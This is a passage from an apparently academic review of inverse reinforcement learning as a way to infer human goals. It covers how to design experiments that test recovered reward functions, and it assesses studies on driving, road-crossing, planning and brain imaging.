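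In one of their simulations, two 100-square grids met the condition when they differed only in how often the walker slipped. A single grid with two different discount factors also met it. An experimenter can vary the discount factor for human participants by ending the game at random. If the game continues with probability 0.9 after each step, a reward one step later is worth 0.9 as much, on top of any discounting from the participant's own impatience.

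An experiment that only just meets the condition gives unreliable estimates in practice. Suppose that in the second hall the doors lead to the usual rooms nine times in ten and to the opposite rooms otherwise. The log-odds of going left then change by only a fifth of the difference in value between the rooms. The analyst has to multiply the observed change by five to recover that difference, so an error of 0.2 in the measured change becomes an error of 1 in the estimate. With a complete swap, the same error would become 0.1. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, the result is stable only when the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small measurement errors don't grow into large errors in the answer.

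Sometimes the right reward function can't be identified, no matter how many environments a person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any situation with a feature that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. A woman may enjoy sunny mornings, but since she can't bring them about, her enjoyment never affects which way she walks, and no record of her walks will reveal it.

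An analyst can sometimes predict behaviour correctly without knowing the exact reward, and the paper's most useful result gives the condition for this. Rewards that fit behaviour in two environments all give the same prediction for a third if and only if observing the person in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In terms of the matrix, adding the third environment must raise the rank by exactly |*S*|. Rolland and colleagues simulated a walker on a grid, pushed about by wind. Four environments with different winds left the reward undetermined, but every reward that fitted them predicted the right behaviour under new winds. In a model of a firm's investment, two environments with mild swings in productivity were enough to predict behaviour when the swings were at least fifteen times as large.

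If a third environment meets this *transfer condition*, a wrong forecast there is evidence against the whole account, because none of the other fitted rewards would have got it right either. An environment that fails the condition helps the experimenter choose among those rewards, but a wrong forecast there may only mean that the analyst had picked the wrong one.

Both theorems assume that the planner is known, and Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow their idealised model. Two environments can also point to the same reward when the assumed planner is wrong. The woman who looks only two steps down each corridor ignores the valuable object whether it is five or six steps away, so an analyst who assumes she has full foresight will infer the same wrong reward from both environments. The third environment should therefore differ from the others in whatever the assumed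 planner is most likely to have wrong.

### A forecast checked by a randomised trial

Economists have run this kind of test on real families. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the organisers randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as controls.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model of how couples decide each year whether to have another child, and whether each child will study, work or stay at home. They used data from the control families, and from the treated families only before the subsidy began, so nobody in the data had received it. Families also paid no school fees whose variation could have stood in for a subsidy. But a family that sends a child to school gives up the wages the child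 could earn. A subsidy of 100 pesos should matter about as much as a wage that is 100 pesos lower, so Todd and Wolpin could use differences in wages to predict how families would respond to the subsidy.

For children aged 12 to 15 in the treated villages, the model's forecast of attendance was within one percentage point of the actual rate, about three-quarters for both girls and boys. This was an easy test, because most of these children would have attended without the subsidy. The effect of the subsidy was harder to predict. For girls, the model forecast a rise of 10.1 points based on the treated families' circumstances in 1997, and the experiment's own estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys, it forecast a similar rise, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Among children who had fallen behind and had finished sixth grade, the model overpredicted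 attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

The journal version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), concludes that the predicted effects track the experimental ones. That seems fair for girls. For boys, the model slightly underestimated attendance without the subsidy and overestimated the subsidy's effect, and these errors offset each other to produce a close match in attendance with the subsidy. Any test that changes an environment should therefore score the predicted change as well as the predicted level.

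Researchers commonly revise a model until it fits their data. Todd and Wolpin avoided this by fitting their model without the families' responses to the subsidy. But they did not compare it with a model that lacked long-run planning. A rule such as "send the child to school if the lost wage, minus any grant, is below a certain amount" might have forecast the same response. Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier studies that did compare rival models. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise forecast how many workers at one firm would accept a bonus for retiring, using only data from before the offer, and their planning model beat a purely statistical one. Keane and Wolpin forecast young men's later occupations. Their planning model did better than a statistical one for white-collar work and worse for blue-collar work. A version in which the men ignored the future did very badly.

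### Taking the value out of a goal

Psychologists who study animal learning use *outcome devaluation* to distinguish habit from the pursuit of a goal. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing it no longer delivers food. A rat that presses to get the food should press less from the start, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing.

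The experimenter must withhold the food during the test. If the lever still delivered it, the rat could find out that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and a simple learning rule would reduce the pressing even if the rat had no goal. For the same reason, an experimenter working with people should look at their first choices after the change and hide the score until the end.

With the payoffs used earlier, a 4-point object has a weight of 2.4 for someone who gains 0.4 from collecting any object. If one lies on the left-hand route and nothing lies on the right, she goes left 92% of the time. The experimenter then announces that objects of this colour are now worth no points. The reward account predicts that she will go left 60% of the time, because only the pleasure of collecting remains, whereas the habit account predicts that she will stay at 92%. If she stays near 92%, the analyst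 can no longer say that she was going left for the points, although a reward for turning left would still fit her choices.

Telling a participant that "blue now pays nothing" comes close to an instruction, since she may take it as a hint to avoid blue. The experimenter can avoid the hint by saying at the outset that only the first ten blue objects in a session count, which leaves the participant to work out for herself that the eleventh is worthless. The experiment also needs a second colour that keeps its value, because a participant who loses interest in both colours may just be tired.

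### Less time to think

If a recovered reward reflects what people want and not how they plan, it should stay the same when only their planning changes. Time pressure is a convenient test, because people with two seconds to decide have less chance to look ahead but no obvious reason to want different things.

In the two-corridor example, suppose that when the woman has plenty of time, she looks to the end of both corridors and usually goes right, to the object worth 10, five steps away. Under time pressure she looks only two steps ahead, so she nearly always goes left, to the object worth 6. An analyst who assumed full foresight in both conditions would conclude that hurrying had reduced the value of the far object from 10 to nothing.

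To find out whether her foresight or her reward has changed, the experimenter keeps the time pressure and moves the far object to two steps away. If she still wants it as much as before, she'll go right. She'll go left if its value has fallen to zero, or if time pressure has made her switch to heading for the nearest object. Going left would therefore be evidence against a fixed reward combined with shorter foresight, but it wouldn't show which of the other two explanations was correct.

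Hurried people also make more random errors, which shrinks all the fitted weights together. If weights of 6 and 10 become 3 and 5, their relative values haven't changed, so the analyst should compare ratios. The time limit has to apply only to deciding, not walking. If participants had less time to reach the door, a five-step detour would be a worse idea even for a perfect planner, and a shift towards the near object wouldn't be evidence about foresight.

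### Using a recovered reward

Another approach is to use a recovered reward and check whether it has the effect its interpretation suggests. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach newcomers a web game with rewards recovered from other players. In each 15-second game, players used the cursor to touch as many targets as they could. About five targets a second appeared at random, and each vanished after one second. The researchers recovered two reward functions from a strong player, who had touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and two from a weak player, who had touched 20 and 21.

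Newcomers played one ordinary game. In their second game, a recovered reward function set the points for each target, which the game showed by how much of the target's centre it filled in. A control group played with every target still worth one point. The researchers told players to maximise their points but secretly measured how many targets they touched.

The first experiment recruited 2,257 people and analysed 1,078, after excluding mainly those who didn't use a mouse or had played before. One of the strong player's reward functions raised the average to 35.1 targets, against 31.9 for the control group (*p* = 0.035 after correction for testing two functions). The researchers had recruited the groups at different times instead of assigning people at random, so they ran a second experiment with random assignment, recruiting 3,898 people and analysing 2,021. The effect almost disappeared,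 with averages of 33.4 and 33.1 (*p* = 0.374). This time the best group, at 35.1, used a reward function from the weak player (*p* = 0.034). In the first experiment the researchers had expected that function to make people worse. They did not correct the second experiment's results for testing four functions, and a standard correction would have raised the 0.034 to about 0.14.

Even a clear success would have been weak evidence of how the strong player decided. It would have shown that a certain pattern of points helps newcomers, whether or not the strong player decided that way. None of the three claims about a recovered reward depends on such a result. Rucker and colleagues are cautious about what recovered reward functions represent and prefer to regard them only as information about behaviour.

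The study contains an accidental induced-reward test, because every target was worth exactly one point to the two players. If points were all they cared about, a correct method should have given every target the same reward. Instead, the recovered rewards varied with the target's location and the cursor's movement. Rucker and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to capture the players' strategies. But it means the functions mixed what the players wanted with how they moved and planned.

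Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, come closer to the structural claim. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. Each participant made onion soup in a kitchen next to another cook, who had to walk much further for onions. Participants could put an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but doing so lowered their own score. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The researchers recovered one reward function for each group, and the Latino group's function assigned a higher value to the other cook having an onion.

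They then moved both reward functions to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, sharing was worth more relative to cooking under the Latino group's function than under the White group's. In a quite different problem, an agent with a fluctuating bank balance had to decide at each step whether to give a unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers replaced "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" by hand and kept its recovered value. With the agent's own resource worth 1, that value was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The simulated agent with the Latino group's values donated more often.

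No people took part in the new layouts or the donation problem, so the results show only what the recovered rewards predict. Oliveira and colleagues say that future research should check whether the two groups really differ in this way. Anybody could also have predicted from the sharing rates, without IRL, that one group would donate more. A more distinctive prediction is that people, like the simulated agents, will give more when their own balance is high and the other's has run out. A test with people could compare that pattern with the rule "give about as often as you shared onions".

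Their data already include one change of conditions that real people experienced. In the second round, participants took over the disadvantaged kitchen, and a computer-controlled cook helped a randomly chosen half of them. In the third round, participants returned to the better kitchen. Those who had received help shared far more than in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. The researchers fitted their reward functions to the first round only, and none of the features recorded whether a participant had received help, so these functions would predict no difference between the two groups. An analyst could add a feature for past help, but would then have to test the new function on fresh data.

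### How many choices a test needs

In all these designs, the experimenter decides which situations people face, and a good decision can save hundreds of trials. Suppose the reward model predicts that a participant will take the right-hand route 62% of the time, and a rival predicts 55%. The *likelihood ratio* states how much more probable the observed choices are under the first model than under the second. Each time she goes right, it is multiplied by 62/55, or 1.13, and each time she goes left, by 38/45, or 0.84. If the reward model is true and gives probability *p* to a right turn where the rival gives *q*, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

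$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

per choice. Here *D* is 0.010. A ratio of 20 is a common threshold for strong evidence, and its logarithm is 3.0, so the experiment needs about 300 choices on average.

The earlier layout, with one toy close by on the left and two further along on the right, needs far fewer choices. The reward model predicts 80% right turns there, and the nearest-toy rule predicts 20% if she follows it four times in five. *D* is 0.83, so about four choices are enough on average.

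| Reward model predicts | Rival predicts | *D* | Choices needed on average | Choices needed for a 90% chance of a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 55% | 0.010 | 300 | about 800 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 37 | about 95 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.832 | 4 | 9 |

The last column is the one to use for planning, because an experiment sized by the average misses the threshold about half the time. If both sets of predictions are fixed in advance, a false model will reach the threshold ratio of 20 over the true one at most 5% of the time, even if the experimenter checks after every choice. The experimenter can therefore stop as soon as either model reaches it.

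A computer can search thousands of layouts for those with the largest *D*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar search for environments that reveal the reward itself. They found that a handful of environments is enough if the experimenter can choose any environment. When the choice is restricted, repeatedly adding the most informative environment available does nearly as well as the best possible set of the same size.

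The search is only as good as the predictions that go into it. With only 20 mornings of data, the range of toy weights given earlier, 0.41 to 2.94, produces predictions from 60% to 95% for the two-toy layout. Fitting the model therefore requires many choices per person, even if the test itself needs few.

### A complete protocol

The following plan combines induced payoffs, new layouts and devaluation. Participants repeatedly choose between two equally long routes through a virtual room, collecting tokens worth 1, 2 or 4 points on the way.

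1. **Name the rivals.** Alongside the reward model, the researchers write down three rules: head for the nearest token, head for the most valuable single token, and keep to the left. They add behavioural cloning as a benchmark.
2. **Fit the models.** Each of 40 people makes 200 choices in a varied set of rooms, with colours and payoffs matched differently for each person. The analyst registers a weight for every colour before learning what it paid, and then checks the spacing.
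3. **Simulate.** The researchers generate artificial participants from each model, with 200 fitting choices each, and run the whole analysis on them. If it often picks the wrong model, they change the design before testing anyone.
4. **Choose the test rooms.** They search for layouts that nobody has yet seen and on which the models disagree. The table shows the predicted share of right turns for someone who values each point at 0.5 and nothing else, assuming that people follow each rival rule 80% of the time.

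| Test room | Reward model | Nearest token | Most valuable token | Keep left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a 1-point token close by on the left, a 4-point token further along on the right | 82% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| B: a 4-point token on the left, four 2-point tokens on the right, one of them the closest | 88% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| C: room B after the 2-point tokens stop paying | 12% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

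Room A can't separate the reward model from the rule about the most valuable token, and room B can't separate it from the nearest-token rule, so the experiment needs both. Room C mainly tests cloning. A cloning model trained to predict choices under the old payoffs, with no information about what tokens pay, would still predict that people turn right about 88% of the time in room C.

5. **Register the predictions.** Before the test, the researchers publish a prediction for each person in each room from every model, with all the fitted numbers frozen.
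6. **Collect enough choices.** Each person makes 20 choices in each room, with room C last and no running score. Ten choices in room A would give a better than 90% chance of a ratio of 20 against the nearest-token rule if the fitted weights were exact. Doubling that allows for errors in the weights. With 40 people whose true rates differ by about 15 points, the average for each room will be accurate to within about five points.
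7. **Apply the rule for rejection.** The researchers reject the reward model for this task if, for more than half of the participants, one of the rivals reaches a ratio of 20 over it across the three rooms. They also reject it if the average share of right turns in any room is more than 10 points from the model's prediction and the 95% interval for that average excludes the prediction. The second condition matters because a model can beat every rival on the list and still be wrong. They count the result as support only if neither condition holds and the reward model reaches a ratio of 20 over every rival for at least two-thirds of the participants. Any other result is inconclusive.

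## Do recovered rewards agree with evidence other than choices?

A reward model could pass every step of that protocol and still misdescribe how people choose, because different procedures can lead to the same choices. Testing the process claim, that a person represents something like the recovered reward and uses it to choose, requires evidence other than choices. Researchers have looked for such evidence in questionnaires, mouse clicks and brain scans.

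### Agreement and reliability

Suppose a researcher fits a toy weight to each of 50 people's walks across their living rooms and also asks them how much clutter bothers them. If the weight measures a wish to tidy up, people with higher weights should report being more bothered. Psychologists call this agreement between different measures of the same thing *convergent validity*.

*Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between two measurements of the same people on different occasions. Suppose the researcher estimates each person's weight from 20 mornings in March and again from 20 mornings in June. With so few mornings, an estimate of a true weight of 1.39 is typically off by about 0.56. If people's true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 and don't change between March and June, the two sets of estimates will correlate at only about 0.44. People whose estimates are 1 above average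 in March will, on average, be only 0.44 above average in June, because more than half of the March difference was due to chance. With 400 mornings each time, the correlation would be about 0.94.

Unreliable measures also hide real relationships:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here *R*~1~ and *R*~2~ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If the toy weights have a reliability of 0.44 and the questionnaire 0.8, even a perfect relationship will appear as a correlation of 0.59. A large enough sample can still show that a relationship exists, but it won't make any one person's weight reliable.

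A weight can be highly reliable and still not mean what the researcher thinks. If the woman is in fact following the left-hand wall, her toy weight can be the same in March and June and wrong both times.

### Impulsive drivers

Researchers have long been puzzled that people who describe themselves as impulsive often don't behave impulsively in laboratory tasks. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, suspected that the tasks were too simple, so they had 47 students drive a simulated car along a busy highway, as fast as possible without crashing. The students also filled in the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a standard questionnaire, and did two standard tasks. In delay discounting, they chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In go/no-go, they pressed a key for one signal and held back for another.

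| Measure | Correlation with self-reported impulsivity |
|---|---|
| Highway score | −0.46 |
| Number of overtakes | −0.35 |
| Number of crashes | 0.15 |
| Average speed | 0.08 |
| Errors in go/no-go | 0.07 |
| Delay discounting | 0.01 |

The highway score did much better than the standard tasks, but it isn't a recovered reward. This part of the study therefore supports using lifelike tasks, with or without IRL.

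The researchers then fitted a reward function to each student's driving with adversarial IRL. They divided the possible combinations of speed and distance to the car ahead into 121 cells. In four of them, more impulsive students had higher rewards. Some of these four cells represented driving at top speed right behind another car. The fitted reward also correlated with impulsivity between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before a student changed lanes and overtook, with a correlation of 0.46. There was no such correlation when students overtook without changing lanes, which is safer. Lee and colleagues conclude that impulsive people attach high rewards to risky situations.

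Finally, they tried to predict each student's questionnaire score. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.48 when they were based on five driving statistics, and at 0.72 when they were based on the recovered rewards.

The figure of 0.72 is probably too high, because the researchers selected rewards for the model using data from all 47 students, including those whose scores it then predicted. They entered all five driving statistics, but only the rewards that correlated with the questionnaire. They had examined 196 rewards, 121 for cells and 75 for moments around overtaking and crashing. In a group of 47, an unrelated measure will reach a correlation of 0.35 in either direction about 1.6% of the time, so about three of the 196 would do so by chance. Ten passed the researchers' threshold, which was about 0.35. That is more than chance would usually produce if the ten were independent,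 but several were neighbouring moments whose rewards rise and fall together. The study was not preregistered.

Even if the correlation is real, a liking for danger might not explain it. A student who brakes too late will often be at top speed right behind another car. An algorithm that assumes competent planning can infer a preference for tailgating when the student is only slow to react. Slow reactions would also explain why the impulsive students scored badly.

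A larger study found a weaker relationship. In *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior*, Jeong and Ahn (2026) had 309 people in South Korea and the United States cross simulated roads, and compared their behaviour with their answers to a questionnaire about risk-taking. Among the fifth of participants held out for testing, about 62 people, predictions from recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.31 with questionnaire scores, while predictions from behavioural statistics had a correlation of 0.22. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the differences between people's scores, compared with 52% for the earlier correlation of 0.72.

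### Foresight, anxiety and impulsivity

Kim and colleagues reanalysed the highway drives of the same 47 students, so those results are not an independent check on the earlier study. They also analysed 52 people in the road-crossing task. They compared the questionnaires with estimates of each person's foresight (how far ahead they looked), not with the rewards. One measure was how much a person's foresight varied between situations. The other was the *shift* near a vehicle, which is their average foresight when a vehicle was close minus their average in safer situations. The table gives rank correlations before and after adjusting for task score.

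| Measures compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for task score |
|---|---|---|
| Variability of foresight and anxiety, crossing | −0.295 (*p* = .033) | −0.225 (*p* = .108) |
| Shift near a vehicle and motor impulsivity, crossing | −0.175 (*p* = .214) | −0.245 (*p* = .080) |
| Shift near a vehicle and motor impulsivity, highway | +0.290 (*p* = .048) | +0.423 (*p* = .003) |

More anxious pedestrians varied their foresight less, but after the adjustment this correlation could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also simulated pedestrians whose foresight did not depend on the situation, and the correlation with anxiety was still −0.24. So anxious people may differ in how far ahead they look overall, rather than in how flexibly they vary it with the situation.

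*Motor impulsivity*, the tendency to act without thinking, has correlations of opposite sign in the two tasks. Near a vehicle, the typical pedestrian looked less far ahead, while the typical driver looked further ahead. Kim and colleagues explain the opposite signs by noting that more impulsive people shifted more in the usual direction for each task. On the highway, the average shift was 0.40 steps for the least impulsive third of drivers and 0.93 for the most impulsive third.

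This reading is coherent, and simulations give the highway result some support. When the researchers gave simulated drivers the same mixture of foresight in every situation, the correlation with impulsivity fell to about zero. But an account that fits either a positive or a negative correlation is hard to refute. A fair test would use a new task, measure the direction of the usual shift in one group, and predict the sign of the correlation in another.

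The highway shift is also hard to measure. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model on the same recordings, the drivers' shifts in different training runs correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28. A retest on another day could hardly do better, since it would use new data. Averaging three runs, as they did, raises the reliability to between 0.4 and 0.5. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation of 0.423 implies a true correlation of about 0.7. That would be remarkably high in a field where tasks and questionnaires usually correlate weakly, so chance probably inflated the observed correlation.

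The recovered rewards were steadier. Rewards from the standard and new methods had correlations of 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, nearly as high as those between two training runs of the new method (0.80 and 0.87). This makes it less likely that the rewards are accidents of training, but it doesn't rule out errors from assumptions that the methods share. For example, two analysts who both assume that the woman at the corridors looks all the way down them will wrongly agree that she puts no value on the far object.

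None of these figures measures the test-retest reliability of the rewards. Lee and colleagues report a reliability of 0.72 between the two halves of their driving session, but that figure is for the score, not the rewards. To claim that a reward function describes a lasting trait, a researcher would need to fit it to the same person's driving on different days.

### Watching people plan

*Process tracing* records the steps that lead up to a choice. One way is to hide information until people click on it, so that their clicks show what they considered and when.

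In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (2022), Jain, Callaway and colleagues had people guide a cartoon spider through a web with six possible routes, each three steps long. Every location held a gain or loss of up to $48, with the largest amounts usually at the ends of the routes. Before choosing a route, participants could reveal the amounts at as many locations as they liked, for $1 each.

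The researchers read the click sequences from one experiment and added a new strategy to their list whenever no existing one fitted. The final list had 79 strategies in 13 types. Some people looked at the final locations first and stopped as soon as they found a large gain. Others looked only one step ahead, worked backwards from the best ending, or didn't look at anything. The researchers then used a program to estimate which strategy each person had used in each round, assuming that people tend to keep the same one from round to round. People's strategies varied with the layout of the gains and losses, with their experience, and between individuals.

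Across four versions of the task, people's clicks were about four to six times as probable under the best-fitting strategies as under random clicking. Beating random clicking is a weak test for a set of 79 strategies, some of which the researchers had added to fit particular sequences. But the main finding, that people plan in many different ways, hardly depends on the exact list, and it is a problem for any IRL method that assumes everyone plans the same way.

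A participant's clicks can contradict a recovered reward. Suppose she clicks to reveal only the three nearest locations, finds $4 on the left, goes left and loses $48 at the end. An analyst who sees only her route, and assumes she knew what was there, will conclude that she doesn't mind losing $48, but her clicks show that she never looked at the final location.

The same approach would work in the living room if the experimenter hid the toys and puddles until the woman clicked on them. Suppose the fitted reward gives puddles a large negative weight, but she regularly sets off without revealing where any of them are. Then she can't be weighing puddles against toys. She may avoid most puddles only because she follows the left-hand wall and they are on the right. If she reveals both toys and puddles before each crossing, the result is consistent with the process claim, though she might still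 be combining what she saw by some simple rule.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are indirect evidence and that having to click may disturb how people normally decide. A $1 fee gives people a reason to look at less than they otherwise would. An experimenter could check for this by repeating the task in the same rooms with everything visible and comparing the choices.

Researchers can also apply IRL to the clicks themselves, treating each click as an action that takes effort. Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) did this to estimate how effortful each person finds thinking about the future. They found that people who find it more effortful may also tend to neglect long-term consequences and act without planning. In a doctoral dissertation, Felso reports that a model that included this effort explained people's planning better than simpler models did. On this account, the short-sighted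 woman at the corridors would have an ordinary liking for the far object but a strong dislike of thinking that far ahead. Researchers could not separate the two from recordings of her route alone.

### Asking people

Asking the woman why she goes left would be simpler, and her answer could reveal something the analyst had not thought of, such as a sticking door. But people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using plausible theories about it rather than by observing their own thoughts.

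If the woman says she goes left for the toys, and the fitted reward gives toys a high weight, her explanation agrees with the reward. But like the shoppers, she may be mistaken about her reason. She may have inferred it as the analyst did, by noticing that she often ends up picking up toys. Moving the toys would test both her explanation and the fitted reward.

Questionnaires are verbal reports too. Lee and colleagues list some known biases in them, including the wish to look good, a habit of agreeing with statements, and a preference for extreme or middle answers. These biases can lower the correlation between a recovered reward and a questionnaire even when the recovered reward is accurate.

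People's reports are more useful when they concern something specific, such as where they think each door leads, than when they concern reasons.

### Eyes and brains

Eye movements could show what people considered without making them click. They would be particularly useful for the problem in Merker and colleagues' study, where it was impossible to tell from an arm's movements whether someone cared little about a laptop or was just not attending to it. If the person rarely looks at the laptop, a low weight on it is weak evidence of what they want.

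*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* infers attention from driving actions alone. An eye tracker could check these estimates, since a driver estimated to have a strong bias against noticing parked cars should look at them less. The check would be imperfect because people can notice things at the edge of their vision and can stare at things without thinking about them.

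In *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024) made one direct, though preliminary, comparison between recovered rewards and brain activity. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan ten students playing the highway game. They expected the recovered reward to rise and fall with activity in regions that respond to rewards, both when students overtook another car and when they crashed.

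For overtaking, they averaged the recovered reward and the brain signal across the students, from 12 seconds before the event to 12 seconds after. The two curves correlated at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.49 in three parts of the striatum, a region closely involved in processing rewards. For crashes, they found no comparably strong match, even though activity in the striatum fell as expected.

The correlation of 0.76 for overtaking is weaker evidence than it looks. Two smooth curves that both rise around the same event will correlate whatever makes them rise, and overtaking also involves speed, movement and excitement, which could raise the brain signal themselves. A stronger test would be whether the recovered reward predicts the brain signal better than the car's speed or the points earned do. Averaging across students also hides whether each student's brain activity follows their own recovered reward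 more closely than another student's, which is the evidence that bears most on the process claim.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* proposes a more demanding comparison. Its method uses behaviour to infer a reward function and an internal model, meaning what the agent takes to be true about the task, and then looks in neural activity for the changing beliefs that the model predicts. A match would be harder to explain by general excitement, because the beliefs should change at particular moments and in particular directions. Researchers have so far demonstrated the method on simulated agents, whose beliefs they could inspect.

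### When a reward is only a summary

Someone who uses IRL can reply that none of this matters, because a reward function was only meant to summarise behaviour. Economists have long defended their models this way. In 1953, Milton Friedman compared businesses to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he could work out the physics of every shot. Rawat and Rust quote a similar point from Ng and Russell, that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy does.

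The defence works well for simple animals. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) applied IRL to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Worms raised with plenty of food at a certain temperature later move towards that temperature, while worms raised at it without food avoid it. The researchers recovered a value function for the worms' movements, which gives the expected future reward from each state. This function can describe the worms' behaviour well even though, as the researchers note, the worms don't know where they are or how temperature varies around them.

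Kim and colleagues, who don't treat their learned reward as the true one, could defend it in the same way. But a summary has to be short and accurate, and on the highway the time-to-collision heuristic was simpler than their model and predicted drivers' next actions better. Anyone who defends a reward function purely as a concise description has to explain why the heuristic isn't preferable. One possible answer is that the reward-based model came closer to people's crash rates when it drove by itself.

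A researcher who adopts the as-if defence claims that recovered rewards predict people's choices, without claiming that they describe how people make those choices. The researcher can report that impulsive students drive as if risky overtaking were rewarding, but not that these students enjoy the risk, or that a treatment which made risk less enjoyable would change how they drive. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their recovered rewards represent rewards that the students really experienced.

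The structural claim still has to pass its own tests, because calling a reward a summary doesn't make it more likely to predict behaviour in a new environment.

Accepting this defence also means no longer claiming that the recovered reward shows what would be good for the person. A reward of 6 for the near object and 0 for the far one perfectly summarises what the short-sighted woman does at the corridors. But a machine that used this summary to help her would fetch the near object, which is worth 6 to her, and leave the far one, which is worth 10.
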